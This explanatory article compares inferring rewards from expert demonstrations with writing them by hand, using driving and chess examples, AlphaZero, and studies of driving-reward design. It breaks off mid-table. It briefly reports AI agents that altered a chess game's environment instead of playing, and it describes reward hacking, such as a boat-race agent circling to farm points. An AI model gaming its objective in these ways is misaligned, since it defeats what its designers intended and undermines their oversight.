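# Inferring a Reward from Expert Behaviour or Designing One by Hand

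## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to infer one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a score. The reward function is the rule that produces this score. It gives a number to each state the program can be in, or to each action it can take there, and the program adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total over time. Somebody has to supply the rule. For chess, it can be written in one line, because only the result counts. For driving, caring for a patient or writing well, nobody knows how to write the rule down in full, although plenty of people do these things competently.

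Inverse reinforcement learning takes records of an expert at work and estimates a reward function that would explain what the expert did. A program can then train on the estimate as it would on a hand-written reward. Whether this works better than writing the reward by hand depends on details that require some vocabulary to explain.

### A lorry on the motorway

A reward function is usually defined as part of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a car has come up behind a slow lorry. The numbers below are invented and far too simple for real driving, but they show every part of the model.

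- The states are Behind (stuck behind the lorry), Clear (open road ahead) and Crashed.
- The actions in Behind are to follow or to overtake. In Clear the car just drives on, and a crash ends the journey.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each next state. Following keeps the car in Behind. Overtaking leads to Clear 999 times in 1,000 and to Crashed once.
- The reward is 1 for each time step in Clear, 0.5 for each step in Behind, and a single large penalty for Crashed.
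- The discount is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its weight with every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the lorry has been swerving, for example, the state has to record it. A reward function can also depend only on what the state and action contain.

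A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Here there are two to compare, always follow and always overtake. Each run of a policy leaves a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the discounted rewards along it. A car that overtakes safely and then has open road for good collects 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which comes to 9.5. The value of a state is the return to expect from there onward under a given policy. For a car that follows the lorry for ever, the value of Behind is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. For a car that overtakes, with a crash penalty of *c*, it is

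$$0.5 + 0.9 \times (0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times c) = 9.491 - 0.0009c.$$

Reward and value are easy to confuse. A step in Behind earns a reward of 0.5 whatever the driver plans to do next, but its value depends on that plan. Van Roy (2025) relates this distinction to ends and means in *Reward Learning*, where a reward is given for what somebody wants for its own sake and value also includes what a state leads to.

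If the crash penalty is 1,000, overtaking is worth about 8.6 and following is worth 5, so the best policy is to overtake. If the penalty is 10,000, overtaking is worth about 0.5, so the best policy is to stay behind the lorry for ever. The best policy switches at a penalty of 4,990. Only the penalty differs between these cases, and somebody had to pick it, although most people who overtake lorries have never thought about what it should be.

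The same calculation can be run in reverse to infer a driver's crash penalty from their behaviour. If the rest of the model is right and drivers choose well by their own standards, a driver who overtakes has a crash penalty below 4,990, and one who always hangs back has a penalty above it. This is a simple example of inverse reinforcement learning, and it is already awkward because the behaviour yields a range of possible rewards rather than a single number.

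### What people want, what they write, and what they add to help

The lorry example came with a reward, but in practice someone starts with a goal and has to turn it into one. DeepMind (2021) described this using Alice, a designer, who has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent. She may think of the task as a sentence ("balance this pole") or as a picture of a won chess position, and she has to translate it into a signal that Bob can learn from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also distinguishes the designer, who has the preferences, from a separate agent, which receives the rewards. Bob receives only the signal Alice wrote and never has access to what she wants.

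The translation can fail even in principle. In the research behind that thought experiment, Abel, Ho, Littman and colleagues studied several kinds of task, such as a set of acceptable behaviours or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can capture. Driving usually presents a more ordinary problem, in that a suitable function may well exist but Alice does not know which one it is.

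Reward shaping adds extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to success. Designers use it because the rewards they care about can be rare, which leaves a learner with little to learn from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, which quickly teaches a vehicle to keep on the road. Combined with the safety rewards, though, the bonus can also accidentally recreate the lorry problem by leaving the vehicle crawling along behind slower traffic.

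Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, and that ideas about how to achieve it belong in other parts of the system. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly criticises shaping terms for letting in people's biases about how to do a task. This advice is hard to follow in driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues describe the reward a learner receives as the true reward plus the shaping reward, but point out that the boundary is unclear when nobody has stated the true objective. For example, people may want a car to keep to its lane for its own sake, or only because doing so tends to prevent crashes. Some shaping techniques are guaranteed not to harm learning, but they all require the designer to set up the shaping separately from the true reward, which isn't possible for someone who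 can't write the true reward.

### Three routes from a task to a policy

The most direct approach is to write a reward function and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. If the resulting behaviour is wrong, the designer adjusts the reward function and trains again.

Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward. It treats the expert's recorded actions as correct answers and trains a model to predict the action from the state, much as one might train a model to label photographs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) cites one of the earliest examples, ALVINN, a neural network that learned to follow a lane. The review also notes that a cloned policy can only imitate actions in its training data. Small errors can also accumulate as the car drifts into situations the expert never encountered.

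Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of recordings, but it infers what the expert was trying to achieve and then optimises that. Both methods count as learning from demonstration, and both suit tasks that people can easily demonstrate but cannot encode in a program, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) puts it.

| Route | Needed from people | Needed from the environment | Result |
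|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reward and optimise it | A reward function, and usually repeated corrections to it | A simulator or real setting for trial and error, or a known model of the transitions | A policy |
| Copy the expert's actions | Demonstrations that include the action taken in each state | Nothing beyond the recorded data | A policy |
| Infer a reward and optimise it | Demonstrations and, in the classic methods, a list of features that might matter | A simulator or a model of the transitions, both to estimate the reward and to optimise it | A reward function and a policy |

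Inferring a reward takes the most computation of these approaches. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods have to solve the decision problem repeatedly, because the only way to check a candidate reward is to work out how someone with that reward would behave and compare this with what the expert did. Cloning avoids this work, so inference needs to offer something that cloning doesn't, and its inventors believed it did.

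### Why anyone would work backwards

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports that he was partly interested in studying humans and animals, whose rewards are difficult to specify, and that he also argued that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does. Ng and Russell gave the problem its first full treatment in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and identifies the size of that set as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

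Economists had been working on much the same problem since at least the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice", and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields independently arrived at closely related mathematics. The economists mostly wanted to predict how people would respond to a change of policy, while roboticists wanted a machine that could perform the task itself.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to make the practical case for inferring a reward. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb, distance from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often, among other things. Writing a reward by hand means giving each of these features a weight. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently specify the weights.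 They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They based this on their own experience with several robots and on conversations with people in industry, not on measurements.

A footnote in the same paper distinguishes between stating a reward in English and writing it as a function of the states in the model. The choice between writing a reward by hand and inferring one depends on this distinction. The reward for driving may be easy to state in English, and the footnote suggests that a driver may really be maximising "personal happiness", but nobody can write happiness as a function of those states.

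Any learner driver roughly understands the goal "merge safely" because they already know what a crash is, what other drivers expect and how close is too close. A reward function has to be defined without that background knowledge. It takes the contents of the state, such as the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and returns a number for every combination of them, including combinations that nobody thought about in advance. Arora and Doshi sketch what a first attempt might look like, with +1 for an action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the traffic within a set distance of the junction, and −1 for one that takes it further away. This captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. The designer can add terms for those gaps, but then has to decide how to weigh them against differences in speed.

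A goal stated in words can lack two things that a reward function needs. The first is a way to measure what the words refer to, which is a problem for "happiness" and, less obviously, for "safely". The second is a set of weights for trading off the things one can measure. In *Learning from humans*, an explainer in The Gradient, Jordan Alexander asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Winning at chess has neither problem, because "checkmate" is already a function of the board.

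Demonstrations help most directly with the exchange rate between goals, such as saving time and avoiding risk. A driver who waits for the next gap in traffic gives up a few seconds to reduce risk, without calculating a rate. Enough such choices narrow the range of rates that could explain the driver's behaviour. Demonstrations help less with deciding what to measure. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the relevant features were known and only their weights were missing, so in their version a person still has to list what might matter.

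Arora and Doshi point out that a rough hand-written reward is good enough in many domains. In the lorry example, any crash penalty from zero up to 4,990 produces identical driving, so a guess of 50 would work as well as 4,000. The case for inference is strongest where the right behaviour depends on a fine balance between several competing considerations.

### The presupposition

Abbeel and Ng's reason for inferring a reward, rather than simply copying the driver, was that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function is the best way to define a task. The field assumes that a reward function is more "succinct, robust, and transferable" than a policy, which lists what to do in each state, or a value function, which gives the return to expect from each state.

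Rawat and Rust give an example from economics that shows the appeal of inferring a reward. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so a model that only summarises Danes' past car purchases provides almost no basis for predicting the effect of a lower tax. Economists instead estimated what car buyers want and used that estimate to compute how buyers would behave under taxes Denmark had never tried. The summary of past purchases corresponds to a cloned policy, and the estimate of what buyers want corresponds to an inferred reward.

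The lorry example shows an advantage and a limit of inferring a reward. Suppose it starts to rain, and the chance of a crash while overtaking rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A policy copied from a driver in dry weather still overtakes. If that driver's crash penalty is 1,000, this is now a mistake, because overtaking is worth less than following, which is still worth 5. Someone who knew the driver's reward could recalculate and choose to follow. But the dry-weather driving only showed that the penalty was below 4,990, which fits a penalty of 100 as well as one of 1,000. In the rain the decision switches at 490, so the driver should overtake if the penalty is 100 and follow if it is 1,000.

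Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a reward can in principle transfer to conditions where a cloned policy cannot, but that demonstrations from a single environment identify the reward only in part. How well it transfers depends on which part they identify. The presupposition therefore concerns the expert's true reward, while a learner only ever has an estimate. Proofs and experiments, both discussed below, can test whether the estimate keeps the advantages.

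## Why is the reward easy to state in chess?

In some tasks nobody has to estimate the reward, because everyone already knows it. Chess is the standard example. Its whole reward function fits in four lines:

- +1 for a win
- 0 for a draw
- −1 for a loss
- 0 in every unfinished position

If later rewards count in full, the return from a game is its result, and the value of a position is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a player wins from a position 50% of the time, draws 30% and loses 20%, the position has a value of 0.3, although its reward is 0.

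Van Roy gives almost the same function, leaving out draws, and notes that a player cares about the queen only as far as it helps them win. Losing the queen therefore doesn't reduce the reward, and the designer can write the four lines without knowing what a queen is worth.

The four lines cover every chess position because the rules already sort positions into won, drawn, lost and unfinished. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of positions at about 10<sup>47</sup>, far too many to score one at a time. Van Roy suggests that rewards are harder to write in complex domains partly because there may be infinitely many states, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the reward in chess is easy to state despite the number of positions.

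### What the chessboard provides

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell sees very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly in the real world, which he contrasts with "artificially defined environments such as the simulated chessboard". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the same argument with a simulated Go board. Five properties of these boards seem to explain the difference.

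The rules of chess define what counts as a win. Checkmate is a win because people agreed that it would be, and they could have agreed on something else. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) tested several alternative versions of chess, including one in which stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, counts as a win instead of a draw. Changing the reward only required changing a rule, not studying what players really want.

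The reward is also checkable, meaning that a program can check the outcome. This matters because learning by trial and error takes so many trials. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 44 million games against itself while learning chess, and no human referee could have scored them. Go needed slightly more care. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. They used a stricter scoring system for training and kept the Chinese rules for matches.

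The board shows nearly everything that matters in a chess game. It leaves out a few facts that the rulebook lists, such as whether each side may still castle, how often the position has occurred before, and how long it has been since a capture or pawn move. The last two can lead to a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero all of this information along with the pieces. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, left repetitions out of the boards they showed to a language model, which was harmless only because none of their test questions involved any.

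Chess also has a single result. An ugly win after six hours scores the same as a brilliant one after twenty minutes, so the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh style against speed.

Finally, the players want opposite results but agree on what a win is and who has won. Russell contrasts this with a program that recommends medical treatments, where the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers may all be relevant.

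These properties can be turned into tests for any task. The last column applies them to joining a motorway.

| Test | Question | Joining a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Does a rule fixed in advance say what counts as success? | Partly. A crash is a failure, but no rule defines a good merge |
| Checkable | Can a program apply the rule without asking anyone? | Partly. It can measure gaps and speeds, but not whether a gap felt safe |
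| Visible | Does the recorded state include everything the result depends on? | Often not. Other drivers' intentions are missing |
| Single | Is there one result, with nothing to trade off against it? | No. Time, risk and comfort all count |
| Shared | Do the people affected accept the same scoring? | Not entirely. A passenger in a hurry and the driver behind may disagree |

Tasks other than games can also do well on these tests. A proof checker, for instance, can determine whether a proof is valid. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) says that inferring a reward is "not obviously sensible" in finance and other areas where the costs and rewards are grounded in real things. A trading firm can read its profit from its accounts, although it still has to decide how much risk to accept. By contrast, Parr gives riding a bicycle as an example of a task that is easier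 to demonstrate than to specify.

### How much is a draw worth?

Draws bring chess closest to failing the "single" test. If a game can only end in a win or a loss, any two reward values rank policies by their chance of winning, as long as the win gets the higher value. A draw needs a third value, and the best move can depend on where it lies between the other two.

Suppose a player can force a draw, or can choose a risky line that wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. Some tournaments give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, which changes the right decision:

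| Scoring (win/draw/loss) | Sure draw | Risky line | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1/0/−1 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 | Take the draw |
| 3/1/0 | 1 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2 | Gamble |

More generally, the risky line is better when its chance of winning exceeds

$$\frac{\text{draw} - \text{loss}}{\text{win} - \text{loss}},$$

which is one half under the first scoring and one third under the second. For any gamble with a chance of winning between these two figures, the scorings recommend opposite moves.

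The right scoring depends on the tournament's organisers, and sometimes on the player's situation, so it can't be determined from the board alone. In the same position, a player who needs a win in the last round to take the title should treat a draw as no better than a loss, while a player who needs only a draw has no reason to gamble.

The choice comes up often because strong players draw many games. When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, 72 were draws. AlphaZero's designers also chose to cut off training games that ran too long and score them as draws, with a reward of 0.

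Changing the value of a draw relative to a win can also give the players a reason to cooperate that the original game didn't have. Under +1/0/−1, whatever one player gains the other loses. Under 3/1/0, where a win scores three points and a draw one, two players who take turns winning get three points each from two games, while two draws would give them only two points each.

Still, the designer has only one number to choose in chess, and can usually look it up in the tournament rules. The crash penalty in the lorry example was also one number, but there were no published rules to take it from.

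### Easy to state, hard to learn from

Knowing the reward doesn't make a program good at chess. A program that loses after 60 moves receives a single −1, which doesn't show which moves caused the loss. A designer could add a reward for each capture, but the program might then take pieces instead of winning. *Learning to Play* reports that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from records of human games or by playing themselves.

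DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself (Quanta Magazine, 2017). The first stage, behaviour cloning, gave AlphaGo a reasonable starting policy, but the human games weren't needed to define its goal because the rules already defined a win. A version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

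AlphaGo Zero, its successor, skipped the human games and started with random moves. Silver and colleagues trained it by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, plus an estimate of the position's value.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses.
3. The program plays the game out against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
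4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value estimates come closer to the actual result.

The result of each game helps train the value estimate for every position in it. Better estimates improve the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Over many games, the program learns which positions are promising, so nobody has to write that into the reward.

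After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score overstates the case against human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

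For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a second network with the same design to predict expert moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and relied on some hand-made features, so its defeat can't be attributed to the human games alone.

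Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that they left out human data because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The research paper adds that expert data may limit a program's performance. In Go, a program can get past that limit by trying a move no expert would play and finding out whether it wins. Without a reliable check on the outcome, a learner that departs from the expert can't easily tell an improvement from a mistake.

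AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, then won 28 games of a 100-game match and lost none. At the time, Stockfish judged positions using hand-made features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights that people had tuned partly by hand. These weights only estimated the value of a position, so choosing them was different from writing a reward for driving, though the two look similar. If the weights were wrong, Stockfish would play worse, but its goal would still be checkmate.

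The learning was harder than "four hours" makes it sound. The program had advantages that a car learning on a real road lacks. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The program had a perfect simulator, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move, and it could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

### Language models that rarely find the right move

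A correct reward is even less help to a learner that almost never earns it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three fairly small language models on about 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They compared two kinds of reward:

- The sparse reward was 1 if the model chose the puzzle's best move and 0 otherwise.
- The dense reward was the estimated chance of winning after the chosen move, so a decent second-best move still earned something. The estimate came from a separate chess network that solved 95.4% of puzzles itself.

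The sparse reward failed completely for two of the three models. The dense reward generally did better, but every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, compared with 60–80% for human experts. Hwang and colleagues then tested how well the models understood the game by giving them a position and up to five legal moves. None of the models ever worked out the resulting position correctly. The researchers concluded that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess and that reinforcement learning alone might not be able to supply it.

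However, the sparse reward measured agreement with a known solution and the dense one used an estimate of value, so neither was the result of a game. *ChessArena* (2025) moved further from win, draw and loss by adding up three weighted scores, for using the right format, making a legal move and matching one of Stockfish's top choices. So even in chess, researchers who wanted a reward that a language model could learn from ended up choosing weights again.

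Later work got more out of a plain right-or-wrong reward by starting with demonstrations. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) began with a model that solved almost no puzzles. If every attempt scores zero, the model can't learn which attempts to repeat, so they first trained it on about 39,000 worked solutions. Stockfish supplied the moves, and another language model wrote an explanation for each as if working out the answer itself.

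| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 40.9% |
| Then reward for the right move only | 48.1% |
| Then the same reward, plus 0.2 for a move with the right start or end square | 41.6% |
| Then the same reward, plus 0.5 for a move with the right start or end square | 39.3% |

Partial credit was meant to help the model learn, but with the larger amount it did worse than with no reinforcement learning. A move that starts from the right square can still be a blunder. Tang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which solved 76.7% of the puzzles, so the plateau at 25–30% was not a limit on language models in general.

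A reward for the right move also doesn't measure the reasoning behind it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models' moves and reduced their false statements about the board. However, a model first trained to name only the best move began to give explanations that didn't fit the move it then chose. Models trained on whole sequences of good moves largely avoided this.

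*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similarly uneven result. Reinforcement learning reduced illegal moves and ended false claims of checkmate, but the accuracy of the model's play still plateaued. The study also notes that chess usually has no single correct move to imitate. Puzzles avoid this problem because their designers choose positions with one clearly best answer.

### When winning isn't the goal

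The chess reward suits someone who wants a program to win by making legal moves. When told to win, AI agents with broader access to a computer have sometimes altered the game's environment instead of playing.

People may also want something other than a win. A club player, for example, may want to practise against an opponent who plays like a person of the same strength. This goal fails the "settled" test because no rule of chess defines what counts as playing like a person. A designer could reward the program for winning half its games, but the program could do that by playing perfectly in one game and resigning at once in the next. The designer can learn how people play only from their games.

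Maia, a program from 2020, learned from human games instead of by playing against itself. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a program called Allie on records of human games to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it and who would win. Allie also learned when people resign. Each record started with the players' ratings, so Allie could learn how play differs between beginners and experts. During a game, it searches further ahead in positions where it expects a person to think for longer.

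The researchers tested Allie and several other systems, including Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They grouped the players into bands of 200 Elo points and measured the gap between each program's performance and the average rating of its opponents, which would be zero for a perfectly matched program.

| | Allie | Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in strength (Elo) | 49 | 146 |
| Largest gap in any band (Elo) | 95 | 336 |
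| Performance against players rated about 2,500 | 2,528 | 2,138 |
| Human moves predicted correctly | 55.9% | 51.6% |

Under the usual Elo formula, the stronger side scores about 57% with a 49-point gap and about 70% with a 146-point gap. Allie couldn't achieve its result by copying human moves alone. Without search, its average gap was 127 points, and it lost badly to strong players. The search relied on estimates of who would win, which Allie had learned from the results of human games. The ordinary chess reward was therefore still useful as one part of a program with a different goal.

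The evidence that Allie matches its opponents' strength is better than the evidence that it feels human to play against. Everyone in the trial knew they were playing a program. Many liked it, but players repeatedly complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses over obvious moves.

Maia and Allie predict what human players will do without inferring what those players want, which is enough when the goal is to resemble them. In the Go experiment, the network trained on human games lost to the self-taught program but was better at predicting professionals' moves, so it would have been the better starting point for a human-like opponent.

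## What goes wrong when people write the reward for a task like driving?

Driving at least partly fails all five of the tests that chess passes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (preprint 2021, journal article 2023) lists eight things that might belong in the reward: progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, taxi firms, regulators and local residents all have a stake in the result, and the right balance between their interests can differ between regions.

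Even progress is awkward to define. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much rather have the second taxi. Obeying the law is even harder to define as a reward, because the penalties for breaking it are fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a single scale.

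Much of what matters about a drive becomes clear only at the end, so designers are tempted to add hints along the way. They also have no accepted way to judge a candidate reward. Knox and his co-authors looked for research on how to measure whether one reward serves the people affected better than another, and found none.

### The price of a crash

To see how well hand-written rewards had worked for driving, Knox and colleagues collected 19 reinforcement learning papers on the task, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, since only one of the ten fully described its learning problem. The number of papers they could assess varied with the question.

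| Question | Assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping? | 19 papers | Clearly in 13, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a drive that crashes halfway outscore staying parked? | 9 rewards | Yes for 7 |
| Must a car crash less often than a drunk teenager before driving outscores staying parked? | 9 rewards | No for all 9 |
| Did the designers adjust the reward by trial and error? | 8 teams | Yes for all 8 |

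Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress on a 10 km trip and deducts 100 points for a crash. Completing the trip scores 10,000. Crashing halfway scores 5,000 − 100 = 4,900, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

A more extreme example comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward was also 1 per metre, but the penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002. The penalty for driving entirely in the wrong lane was 2, which is 100,000 times as large. Knox and his co-authors estimate that a 1 km drive under this reward scores about 501 if it ends in a crash halfway.

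A low crash penalty does little harm as long as the car can have both progress and safety, since arriving still scores 10,000 and crashing only 4,900. The penalty matters when the car has to choose between the two. Say the car is 1 km from its destination, stuck behind a broken-down van, and will run out of time if it waits. Squeezing past gains 1,000 if it works and loses 100 if the car crashes, so going scores better on average even with a 90% chance of crashing.

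Parking scores nothing, so driving scores higher whenever the reward collected between crashes exceeds the penalty for one crash. If the reward is 1 per metre, driving and parking tie when the number of metres between crashes equals the penalty.

| Crash penalty | Driving ties with parking at one crash per |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 metres |
| 100,000 | 100 km |
| 2 million | 2,000 km |
| 1 billion | 1 million km |

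A designer who would accept no more than one crash per million kilometres has to set a penalty of one billion, ten million times the original guess. I doubt anyone would reach this figure by intuition.

Two of the nine rewards did score the parked car above the crash, so Knox and his co-authors calculated the same break-even point for them. Driving tied with parking at about one crash per kilometre under one reward, and at one per 110 metres under the other. For comparison, they multiplied the US crash rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to allow for alcohol, which gives very roughly one crash per 2,000 km. Even the stricter reward would favour driving over parking until the policy crashed about 2,000 times as often as that.

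A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still be far too lenient, because the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which a car gets a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it outscores the parked car.

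Discounting can shrink a penalty further. One of the ten systems used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a crash just over two seconds away counts for only a tenth of its stated penalty. The survey's calculations don't include discounting.

These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing game, where crashing matters less. The designers also had a reason to be lenient, because a learner crashes constantly at first and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that learners given only penalties settled at speeds near zero, and that a reward dominated by safety penalties produced comfortable but overly cautious driving. Knox and his co-authors suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves, though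 someone still has to decide what that level is.

### Adjusting the reward until the driving looks right

All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it between rounds of training. Adjusting the reward this way catches obvious faults, which may explain why the survey found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards. But the designer judges the reward by how one learning program behaves when trained on it, and another program might behave differently.

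For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then ran experiments in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The player can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the player isn't hungry. A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

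Booth and her co-authors trained a simple learner on 5,196 such rewards, changed its discount or learning rate, and trained it again. Each time, they ranked the rewards by the true score the learner achieved. The rankings barely agreed, so which rewards worked best depended on the learner's settings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward, the learner's total true score over training was about 94,000 at a discount of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a set of 107 rewards.

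The same thing happens in driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared an established reward called Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading, with a simpler one based on the share of the route completed. The paper varied the batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the program uses for each adjustment. The figures are driving scores, where higher is better.

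| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

A designer who tested only the smaller batch would have thrown away the reward that went on to do best.

Booth and her co-authors also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, spend an hour designing a reward for the food-and-water game. The participants knew the true score and could have used it as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but nearly all of them (97%) added hints. When food and water were far apart, the best policy for 53% of the final rewards failed at the task. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

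The most common cause of the invalid rewards was that participants scored each state by how good it was, although the learner maximises the total over the whole game. Most participants (83%) did this. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being hungry but not thirsty was acceptable (0.3), being thirsty but not hungry was worse (−0.35), and being both was worst (−1). Under these rewards, the policy with the highest total is to stand at the water and drink forever.

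Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky round trip, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way out, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating until it gets thirsty, and −1 per step on the way back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps. It would earn more, 8.4, by drinking for all 28 steps. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up in this way.

An hour's work on one toy game can't show how often professional teams make such mistakes. But the task was easier than designing a driving reward, which has many more numbers to choose than the game's four and, unlike the game, no known true score to check them against. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that most practitioners still work by trial and error.

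### Paying for the means

The shaping in the 13 driving papers included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. Each is a reasonable guess about how good drivers behave, but each has obvious exceptions. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward.

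A bonus for captures in chess likewise rewards a means as if it were an end, although the number of pieces limits the total bonus. With +1 for a win and 0.1 for each capture, an agent that takes all 15 of the opponent's capturable pieces and then draws scores 1.5, while one that wins quickly with three captures scores 1.3.

In other tasks the learner can keep collecting the extra reward forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two well-known cases. A program in a boat-racing game received points for hitting targets along the course, and learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. A program steering a bicycle received reward for moving closer to its goal, and learned to circle the goal without arriving. Scoring highly in a way the designer didn't want is called reward hacking.

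It would be natural to think that a small reward for a useful step does only small harm. Marklund and his co-authors constructed an example with three states to show that this can be false. Here it is with a reward of 20 for the goal and a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state:

| State | True reward per step | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move, which reaches Means 1% of the time |
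| Means | −1 | Stay, or move to End |
| End | 20 | Nothing. It returns to Common |

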